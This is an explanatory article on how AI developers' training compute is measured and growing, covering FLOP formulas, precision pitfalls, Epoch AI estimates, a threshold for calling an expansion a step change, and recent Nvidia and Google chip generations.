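# How AI companies are expanding their training compute, and what it means for the next training runs

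## What training compute is and how it is measured

Training compute is the total arithmetic that chips perform to produce one AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Every year since 2023, the leading AI developers have multiplied the computing power available to them. It is easy to misjudge whether that growth comes steadily or in sudden steps, and how large a training run it will permit in 2027 and 2028, because people use the word "compute" for several different things: the world's supply of chips, the chips one company uses, the capacity of one data center, and the arithmetic that goes into one model.

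### What the chips do

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers (called parameters or weights) arranged in layers. To process a sentence, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights of the first layer, passes the results to the second layer, and so on to the end. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, which means multiplying grids of numbers. An AI chip is a processor specialized for that job, and it does many multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, has 528 "Tensor Cores" that do matrix multiplication (Nvidia, 2022).

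Training adds a correction step. After the network makes a prediction, the software compares it with the right answer, then runs a second pass backwards through the layers to work out how each weight should change to reduce the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass that produced the prediction. The process then repeats with the next piece of data.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and other data from an enormous collection of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, such as solving maths problems or writing code, and is rewarded for success. The chips are used to generate the attempts as well as to train the model on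 them, and both count towards training compute.

Why do developers want more of it? Mostly because it has worked. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs, though they add that recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from letting models work longer on each answer. Those methods need chips too. So does inference, the running of a finished model for its users. Leaders at most major AI companies have publicly said they want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. (Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on AI, and much of the public evidence on compute comes from it.)

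### The formula and an example

Anyone who knows the hardware behind a training run can calculate its compute as a product of four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues present the method in this form, and so does *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its database of models. Peak speed is the FLOP per second on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilization is the share of that speed that the run achieves, typically 30–50% in large runs. Chips lose the rest to waiting, for instance for data from memory or from other chips.

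Take 100,000 H100s running for 100 days at 40% utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second (989 trillion, more exactly), and a day has 86,400 seconds. So:

100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP

Doubling either the number of chips or the number of days doubles the total. If utilization were 30%, the run would use 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and at 50% it would use 4.3 × 10^26. Epoch AI applies the same calculation to a 2020 image model, which took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single older Nvidia chip, and gets 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The hypothetical run is about 42,000 times larger.

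A second method counts operations and ignores the hardware. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token (a word or fragment of a word), which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds another 4 FLOP. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count. Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the parameter and token counts, because it doesn't require guessing utilization, but those counts are usually unavailable to it for the most advanced models.

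### Why precision matters

The H100's peak of 10^15 FLOP per second is for 16-bit numbers, which are stored as sixteen digits that are each 0 or 1. Numbers with fewer bits are less precise but faster to multiply. Halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so the H100's peak at 8-bit precision is about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

Data sheets add a trap. Nvidia's current specification for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, both with an asterisk. The asterisk stands for "sparsity", a feature that doubles the speed when the network's weights follow a certain pattern. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database divides these figures by two, because to its knowledge most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. Here is the example run again, with utilization still at 40%:

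| Peak speed used | FLOP per second per chip | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10^15 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 6.8 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 1.4 × 10^27 |

Every row assumes the same number of chips and days. The bottom figure, which comes from reading the data sheet carelessly, is four times the top one. A real run may well fall between the 16-bit and 8-bit figures, because the H100 can switch between the two formats from layer to layer.

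A FLOP total without a stated precision is therefore uncertain by a factor of two, on top of any other uncertainty. Epoch AI's database doesn't correct for this and counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so some of the historical growth in training compute comes from the switch to smaller number formats. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI judges that this leaves little or no room for further growth from this source.

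### Who designs, owns and uses the chips

Nvidia designs the chips that supply about two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Google (with its TPU chips), Amazon (Trainium), AMD and China's Huawei design most of the rest. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all these companies' chips except Huawei's. Cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle buy chips in bulk and rent out much of the capacity. Among AI developers, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rent virtually all the capacity they use. Google DeepMind, Meta's Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX) mainly use their parent companies' chips. Because Google designs chips, rents out capacity and develops its own AI, it is hard to tell how much of its hardware DeepMind uses.

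### From the world's supply to one training run

Five terms keep the scales apart:

- **World supply** is all the AI chips that designers have delivered, roughly 20 million by late 2025.
- A **fleet** is all the AI chips one developer uses at a given time, owned or rented, for every purpose.
- A **site** is one data center campus, often several buildings. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* uses a rule of thumb of less than 10 km between buildings, and notes that a network may or may not connect them.
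- A **cluster** is a group of chips on a network fast enough for them to work on one training run.
- A **training run** occupies some or all of a cluster for a stretch of time.

The world supply of compute, like the capacity of a fleet, site or cluster, is measured in operations per second. A training run is measured in total operations, so its size depends on how long it lasts.

A company's total AI compute can be much larger than the compute it uses for a single training run. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Meta trained Llama 3 405B, its largest model of 2024, on 16,000 H100s. Late that year it built a cluster of 100,000. By then its total AI compute was equal to between 500,000 and 800,000 H100s, at least 30 times the number used to train Llama 3 405B. Much of that compute was used to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram.

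### Units that grow at different rates

Chips differ in speed, so the usual unit for counting them is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it as a chip's peak 8-bit speed, without sparsity, divided by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e. The measure compares specifications on paper and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

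Gigawatts measure electrical power and suit data centers, where power is often the constraint. A figure in gigawatts may cover only the computing equipment ("IT power") or the whole facility, including cooling. The whole facility typically needs 20–40% more power at peak than the computing equipment alone. Dollars measure what a buyer pays, and prices vary with the chip, the contract and the year.

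Newer chips do more computation per chip, per watt and per dollar, so computing power usually grows faster than chip counts, power capacity or spending. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in number, while their total computing power doubled. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. The gap can be larger at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that one Nebraska site will grow 4.5-fold, from 199,000 H100e in September 2026 to 904,000 in the third quarter of 2028, with only two thirds more power. The site's estimated cost also rises by two thirds, from $9 billion to $15 billion, but this is not independent evidence of the gap, because Epoch AI calculates cost by multiplying IT power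 by a fixed $38 billion per gigawatt.

Spending and power capacity can give conflicting pictures of a company's compute. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of that year at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Google's and Amazon's chips. Epoch AI also treats the memo with some caution because OpenAI was describing a competitor.

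According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Training compute can grow faster than chip sales because runs can last longer and use a larger share of the world's chips, though neither can increase indefinitely. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of past growth in training compute to more chips, 27% to better chips and 33% to longer runs.

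### What companies disclose and what outsiders estimate

Companies disclose a few useful numbers. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave the company's power capacity for three successive years in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026). Nvidia reports its revenue and has said how many of its recent-generation chips it has shipped. Alphabet, Google's parent, has said that about half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. Nearly everything else is an estimate. Many of the estimates come from Epoch AI, so a flaw in its methods would affect much of what outsiders believe.

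Epoch AI estimates the world supply of chips mainly from the designers' revenue and typical chip prices. Most of its ranges span a factor of about two, and Nvidia's chips are the best documented and Amazon's the worst. The estimates cover delivered chips, which Epoch AI assumes take between one and a half and six months to start work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership divides the chips among owners by combining Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' reports and the buyers' capital spending.

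Epoch AI estimates the size of OpenAI's fleet from its power, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumes that the company's additions each year matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, and divides the power by what each type draws once installed in a server. This gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. An estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills is close, at 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, however, the power method gives 384,000 and the cloud bills give 506,000. OpenAI's fleet therefore grew about 4.5-fold during 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second, a considerable difference when estimating a trend. Estimates of the other developers' fleets are based on weaker evidence. DeepMind's, for example, depends on a guess at its share of Google's chips.

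Epoch AI's analysts use satellite images to count a data center's cooling units, estimate how much heat those units can remove, and infer the site's IT power and then its likely chips. They check the results against building permits and company statements. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and the analysts settled on 147. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Incomplete coverage is a bigger limitation, since the sites in its database held an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI compute as of December 3, 2026.

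When a developer reveals neither the hardware nor the size of a model, Epoch AI may estimate its training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because that would be circular. It also grades the precision of each estimate in its database. "Confident" means that the true value is probably within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is speculative. Training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a factor of 31 equals more than two years of growth in each direction. A single speculative estimate therefore isn't precise enough to distinguish a sudden jump from an ordinary year's growth.

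## When an expansion is incremental and when it is a step change

The compute used to train the largest language models grew about 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2026, according to Epoch AI. All of that growth could still have been incremental. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by roughly the same factor every year, so anyone who knows the factor can predict even a huge increase. Whether an expansion is incremental or a step change depends on how far the actual level of compute is from the predicted one.

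An expansion is a **step change** if a quantity reaches at least three times the level that its earlier trend predicted for that date. If it reaches less than that, the expansion is **incremental**, even if the quantity has grown a hundredfold since the last measurement.

The threshold of three is a convention. A lower one would pick up a lot of measurement error, since even the compute estimates that Epoch AI grades as "confident" can be off by a factor of three. With a threshold of ten, a developer could get almost a year and a half ahead of the trend in training compute without the expansion counting as a step change.

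AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden jumps in the history of technology, makes the same comparison in years. It measures how many years early the progress arrived and counts a jump as substantial if that is at least ten. This threshold works for ships and bridges, but training compute that grows fivefold a year would grow almost ten-million-fold in ten years, so no training run is likely to meet it.

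### The arithmetic of steady growth

A quantity that grows by a factor of g each year grows by a factor of g^t in t years. At 5× a year, Epoch AI's figure for frontier training runs, it grows by a factor of 5^0.25 ≈ 1.5 in three months. The time it takes to grow by a factor of m is log m ÷ log g years. At 5× a year, a doubling takes log 2 ÷ log 5 ≈ 0.43 years, or 5.2 months, and a tenfold rise takes log 10 ÷ log 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or 17 months.

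Suppose a developer's largest run was exactly on trend and its next run uses ten times as much compute. If the next run comes 17 months later, it is also on trend. If it comes only three months later, the trend predicted a rise of 1.5×, so the run is 6.7 times the predicted level and counts as a step change. A tenfold increase from an on-trend run counts as a step change only if it comes within nine months.

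Other quantities grow more slowly. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity of chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same rate for the most powerful AI supercomputers between 2019 and 2025.

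| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling | Tenfold rise | Threefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5× | 5.2 months | 17 months | 8 months |
| World's total AI capacity | 3.3× | 7 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| Chips sold each quarter; leading supercomputers | 2.5× | 9 months | 30 months | 14 months |

The last column shows how far ahead of its trend a quantity must be to count as a step. A tenfold rise in 17 months is on trend for training runs, but for the leading supercomputer it would be 2.7 times the predicted level, which is almost a step.

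### Choosing the trend line

Two people can apply this test to the same expansion and disagree if they fit different curves to the earlier data. In an extreme case, AI Impacts put the steamship *Great Eastern* around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a hyperbolic curve, which steepens faster than an exponential.

The shape of the curve is less of a problem for training compute. Epoch AI analyzed models released up to May 2024 and compared a simple exponential with three alternatives: a change of slope, a sudden break and ever-faster growth. For notable models overall, none of the three fit robustly better. For the ten largest runs at any given time, Epoch AI did find a break around 2018, when it says growth slowed to about 4.2× a year. That figure leaves out two outliers, the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo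 Zero, which spent most of their compute on simulating games. Including them lowers the estimate of recent growth to 3.3× a year, which shows that exceptional runs can distort the trend people use to judge later ones.

Uncertainty about the growth rate is more of a problem, at least over long periods. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× for its estimate of fivefold annual growth. Trend lines at 4× and 5× are only 25% apart after one year, but they differ by a factor of about three after five years. By then, an error in the assumed rate could be enough to make an expansion look like a step change. Starting from a recent point on the trend line is safer.

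Whether an expansion looks like a step change also depends on how models are dated. In the podcast episode *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (Filan, 2024), Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said that he plots models by release date because outsiders often don't know when training began. If compute grows 5× a year, moving a release by one month changes the compute expected from the trend by 14%, and moving it by eight months changes it by a factor of three. Sevilla also said to expect the models that companies are testing internally to be potentially two or even four times larger than the public ones. Anyone who compares one company's unreleased model with its competitors' released models may therefore mistake this gap for a step change.

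An acceleration is different from a step change. The capacity of chips sold each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023, before it slowed to 2.5-fold. If two quantities started out equal, the one growing sixfold a year would be three times as large as the one growing 2.5-fold after 15 months, without any exceptional quarter. It then makes more sense to draw a new trend line than to call the latest quarter a step change. The rule of thumb in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* is to keep the old line after one jump and start a new one after two in a row.

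Anthropic's safety policy includes a test for acceleration, though it applies to AI capabilities, not compute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the policy as requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's own contribution, rather than extra compute, must also plausibly explain the speed-up.

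### GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI scaled its training compute by about 4.5× a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4, though many people remember GPT-4 as a leap. GPT-3, released in late May 2020, used about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25, or 64 times as much. Over those 33 and a half months, growth of 4× a year would have multiplied compute by 48, and growth of 5× a year would have multiplied it by 89.

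The training compute estimate for GPT-3 is solid. The model has 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The GPT-4 estimate is much less certain, because Epoch AI puts its margin of error at a factor of 31 in either direction.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 16 bits. Over 95 days at the usual 30–50% utilization, the run would have used between 1.9 and 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which agrees with Epoch AI's estimate. To be a step above the 5× trend, GPT-4 would have needed 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips in the leak could not have done that in 100 days even at 100% utilization,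 which no real run achieves, so if the leak is roughly right, GPT-4 was not a step change in compute.

Checking GPT-4 against Epoch AI's growth rate is somewhat circular, because Epoch AI calculated that rate partly from GPT-4. Using only the growth up to mid-2020 avoids this problem. Epoch AI reports that training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models up to then, and 6.9-fold a year for the ten largest. Extrapolating those rates to March 2023 gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That range is wide, but GPT-4 used only 2.5 times as much compute as the lowest prediction.

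Other companies' models also filled much of the gap between the two GPT releases. Epoch AI finds that Megatron-Turing NLG, from Nvidia and Microsoft, and Google's PaLM both set compute records in that period and lie close to the line. Google's Gemini Ultra followed in December 2023 with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at the two growth rates gives 4 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP for that date.

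Sevilla told Filan that he puzzles a lot over why the line is so straight, and he had two guesses. The first is that a very large run can go wrong and waste a lot of money, so developers prefer to learn at each scale before moving to the next. The second is that developers gain by waiting, because better methods and chips will let them achieve more with the same money later. Both would discourage a developer from jumping far ahead of the trend, though neither makes it impossible.

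### One expansion at several levels

The same event can be a jump by one measure and unremarkable by another. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The same is true of a compute expansion, which can increase the compute at a site, in a fleet, in the world's supply and in a training run by very different factors.

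If a site was on trend, a new building that doubles its capacity isn't a step change even for the site, because doubling falls short of the threefold threshold. The effect on the developer's whole fleet is smaller. When a site that makes up a share s of a fleet grows by a factor of M, the fleet grows by a factor of 1 + s × (M − 1). If the site held a tenth of the fleet's capacity, doubling it adds 10% to the fleet. A single new site could triple a fleet only if it had twice the capacity of everything the developer already used.

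An expansion can add a large number of chips and still be incremental. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported in September that the company would soon have nearly 1.44 million chips in operation, up about 85% from 780,000. Computing power would rise by more if the new chips are faster than the old ones, but the increase in chip count alone is well short of a step change.

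A new site has no trend of its own, so the natural comparison is with the largest site before it. The largest now is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100e. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest site grows 2.5-fold a year, as the leading supercomputers have, it would have about 4.4 million by then, so Hyperion would be slightly below trend despite being an enormous building project.

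Even when a new chip is much faster than its predecessor, most measures of computing power rise gradually, because designers ship the new chip alongside older ones and owners keep their old chips running. Suppose a new chip is three times as fast as its predecessor and makes up a fifth of one quarter's shipments. The average chip shipped that quarter is then only 1.4 times as fast, and the average chip in the world has barely changed. Growth can still be uneven. According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for an average increase of 49% a year since 2023.

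The levels differ most when a developer rents capacity. Suppose a developer has a fleet of 1 million H100e, and its largest cluster has 100,000. It rents a finished site with a single cluster of 500,000, much as Anthropic has rented capacity from SpaceXAI. The developer's fleet grows by half, which is incremental however quickly it happens. Its largest cluster grows fivefold, which is a step change if it takes a month. The world's supply doesn't change, because the chips were already running or ready to run.

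Deals like this let developers increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows, by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total, and a group that has half can double its share only once.

### Flat runs in a growing fleet

A fleet can also grow smoothly while the training runs on it stay the same size. A developer may use its new chips for experiments or for serving customers, and then use many of them for one very large run.

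Something like the first half of this happened after GPT-4. In the following two and a half years, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Growth of 5× a year would have brought them to 56 times GPT-4's compute. The very largest runs kept growing at about that pace, but they weren't producing the best models. Hardware capacity also grew. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that one site could perform more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month.

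Suppose one of these developers finally trains a model with ten times the compute of its last one. That is a step change compared with the flat period just before it, but the run may still be too small to count as one compared with the fivefold trend from GPT-4 onwards. AI Impacts would lean towards the second comparison, since its method doesn't count delayed progress that arrives all at once. But the method also allows researchers to revise a trend after a few slow years, so the first comparison isn't unreasonable. In such a case it is best to give both results and say which trend each one uses.

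### Releases as steps

A reasonable objection to all of this is that people use models, so releases, rather than the trend line, are what matter, and releases come in steps. A company that builds its product on one model gets nothing from the growth in compute until the next model comes out, and then gets all of it in a day. The same is true of a government that has to prepare for what a new model can do.

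The size of each step in training compute depends on how long a developer waits between models. Epoch AI roughly estimates that OpenAI has historically raised training compute by around 100× with each whole-numbered GPT. At 5× a year, a 100× rise takes 34 months, almost exactly the time between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Had OpenAI released a model every month at the same underlying pace, each would have used about 14% more compute than the last, and the growth would have looked incremental. To release a model with 100 times the training compute every two years, a developer would have to scale tenfold a year, which Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer was unrealistic.

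The models' capabilities follow a similar pattern. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. Epoch AI notes that this length grew by a factor of 36 from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and by a factor of 25 from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second gap between models was shorter, at 29 months, so both improvements correspond to a doubling roughly every six months and fit the longer-term trend.

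The objection is right that the difference between two models, not the trend, matters to someone deciding whether to replace one with the next. But release names are a poor guide to compute. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

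## How chip designers add computing power each year

A chip designer can add computing power by shipping more chips or by making each chip faster. Nvidia and Google matter most because their chips made up 87% of the computing power that the five largest designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at 2.96 million H100 equivalents for that quarter, followed by Google (976,000), AMD (226,000), Amazon (221,000) and Huawei (132,000).

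### Chip generations

Nvidia starts a new chip generation about every two years and sells an upgraded version in between. The H100 began shipping in late 2022, the first Blackwell chips in late 2024 and the first Rubin chips in the second half of 2026. Google announced its seventh-generation TPU, called Ironwood, in April 2025 and its eighth generation a year later. The eighth generation has two versions, the TPU 8t for pretraining and the TPU 8i for later training and for running finished models.

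| Chip | Date | 8-bit speed (10^15 FLOP per second) | Memory | Power per chip | Chips per server, rack or pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Late 2022 | 2.0 | 80 GB | 700 W | 8 |
| Nvidia GB200 (Blackwell) | Late 2024 | 5.0 | 186 GB | 1,200 W | 72 |
| Nvidia GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | Mid-2025 | 5.0 | 288 GB | 1,400 W | 72 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 288 GB | – | 72 |
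| Google TPU v7 (Ironwood) | Preview in November 2025 | 4.6 | 192 GB | – | 9,216 |
| Google TPU 8t | Announced in April 2026 | about 6.3 | 216 GB | – | 9,600 |

These speeds leave out sparsity. Nvidia lists 720 × 10^15 FLOP per second at 8 bits for a rack of 72 GB200s, but that figure includes sparsity, and the speed without it is half as much. The same goes for the GB300. Nvidia's figure for a Rubin rack, 1,260 × 10^15, excludes sparsity, so comparing the listed figures directly makes Rubin look 1.75 times as fast as its predecessor, when it is actually 3.5 times as fast.

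The Ironwood figures come from Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), and the Blackwell power figures come from Lockwood. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), Google's own description of the TPU 8t, gives only a 4-bit speed of 12.6 × 10^15. It adds that 4-bit numbers double the chip's throughput, so the 8-bit speed should be about 6.3 × 10^15.

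How quickly chips get faster depends a lot on the numerical precision. In the roughly four years from the H100 to Rubin, speed rose almost ninefold at 8 bits, or about 70% a year, but only fourfold at 16 bits, or about 40% a year. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, instead of the usual two. Nvidia advertises the GB300 as having 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the first Blackwell chips, and it also has more memory, but it is no faster than the GB200 at 8 bits.

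Google Cloud advertises "nearly 3x higher compute performance" for the TPU 8t and 121 × 10^18 FLOP per second for a full pod. That is nearly three times the 42.5 × 10^18 or so that an Ironwood pod reaches, but the new figure is for 4-bit numbers and the old one is for 8-bit numbers. At 8 bits, the new pod is only about 1.4 times as fast. Gupta and Mugazambi also report up to 2.7 times the training performance per dollar, which equals the ratio of the new chip's 4-bit speed to the old chip's 8-bit speed. A developer that keeps training at 8 bits would probably see a much smaller gain.

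Power per chip has also risen, though more slowly than speed. Nvidia says that a 100-megawatt data center can hold 40,000 Rubin chips, or 2,500 watts per chip, including its share of the site's other power use. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which gives about 2,400 watts for a GB200. So Rubin seems to offer about 3.4 times the 8-bit speed for the same power. This comparison is rough because Nvidia's figure assumes a data center built to its own design. Specifications can also change before a chip is widely available. *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, from Tom's Hardware, gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second, but Nvidia now lists 19.2.

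AMD and Amazon work on a smaller scale. AMD sells its chips to other companies, as Nvidia does, and is also moving to racks. Oracle planned to install the first of AMD's Helios racks in the third quarter of 2026, starting with 50,000 of the new MI450 chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Amazon develops its Trainium chips for its own data centers, with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's quarterly spending on Trainium2 rose from $60 million in early 2024 to $1.34 billion at the end of 2025.

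### Why racks and pods matter

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. During training, software commonly stores about 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weight, its latest correction and some running averages. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 16 terabytes, not counting the data that passes through it. That would fill the memory of 25 eight-chip H100 servers but fit in one Rubin rack, which has 20.7 terabytes.

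Chips that share a model have to exchange results constantly, often several times within each layer, and they can do little else until the results arrive. In a Rubin rack, each chip can exchange data with the others at 3 terabytes per second, but its connection outside the rack runs at 0.45 terabytes per second, nearly seven times slower. Mixture-of-experts models add to the delay because they send each token to a few specialized parts of the model, which may be on any of the chips.

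Faster links raise utilization, which peak speed doesn't capture. Nvidia projects that about 32,800 GB200s in racks would train a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 trillion parameters four times as fast as the same number of H100s, although the GB200's peak 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. The rest of the gain would have to come from links, memory, software or number formats. This is a seller's projection for one type of model, so it is better read as a favorable case than as an average. Still, it suggests that counting in H100 equivalents understates what the newer systems can do.

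At 8-bit precision, a Google TPU 8t pod has about 48 times the speed of an Nvidia Rubin rack, but they are different kinds of system. In Nvidia's rack, a switch lets every chip reach every other chip quickly. In Google's pod, each chip connects directly only to its neighbors in a torus, a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, so messages to distant chips pass through the chips in between.

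Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that a message between two chips in a 1,024-chip torus, arranged 8 × 8 × 16, needs at most 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops, because it never has to go more than halfway round any ring. The torus works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors, as they do when training a model that uses all its parameters for every token. It is slow when any chip may need to reach any other. Google switched to a layout with at most seven hops for the TPU 8i but kept the torus for the TPU 8t.

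A training run can use more chips than a single rack or pod holds. Developers connect many racks or pods with slower networks and arrange the work so that the most frequent data exchanges stay within each one. Google says its new network can link over 134,000 TPU 8t chips, and that its software can spread one training job over more than a million.

### More chips or better chips

The computing power sold in a quarter equals the money that buyers spend on chips multiplied by the performance they get per dollar. Epoch AI publishes estimates of both for every quarter from 2023 to 2025, which makes it possible to split the growth:

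| Period | Growth in spending | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 5.9× | 1.03× | 6.1× |
| First quarter of 2024 to first quarter of 2025 | 1.9× | 1.7× | 3.2× |
| Last quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2.8× |

The surge in computing power in 2023 came almost entirely from higher spending. Buyers spent six times as much and got about the same computing power per dollar. As spending growth slowed, better chips partly offset the slowdown, and by 2025 they contributed slightly more than half of the growth in computing power.

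Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grew by an average of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Until mid-2024 the rate was only 6% a year, because most of the money went to H100s, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Growth then sped up as Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later.

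These spurts average out to much steadier growth over several generations of chips. Epoch AI calculates that a GB300 delivers 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100, which came out in 2016. That is also an increase of about 49% a year over nine years.

Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes recent progress look better than it was for some buyers. These prices exclude any profit the companies make on renting the chips out, which is part of why a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e appears to buy almost six times as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100.

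Second, the performance measure includes the GB300's extra 4-bit speed. For 8-bit training, the GB300 is a slightly worse buy than the GB200 because it costs more and is no faster. Counting the GB300 at its 8-bit speed lowers the growth over 2025 from 1.8-fold to about 1.5-fold for performance per dollar, and from 2.8-fold to about 2.3-fold for computing power sold.

The 8-bit computing power of Nvidia's shipments grew about 2.4-fold between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, while the number of chips shipped stayed about the same. Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of spending on Nvidia's chips by its estimates of their prices gives about 1.2 million chips in each of those quarters.

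That result depends partly on which chips are included and what counts as one chip. More than a quarter of the 2024 chips were H20s, a slow model that Nvidia made for China, and without them the number of chips grew by about a third. A Blackwell chip also contains two large pieces of silicon, while an H100 contains one. If each piece is counted separately, Nvidia's output grew by about two thirds, so part of the apparent improvement in chips comes from putting more silicon in each package.

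The leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as quarterly chip sales since 2024, but more of their growth came from increased spending. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that their hardware cost doubled every year. Performance per dollar improved by only about 26% a year.

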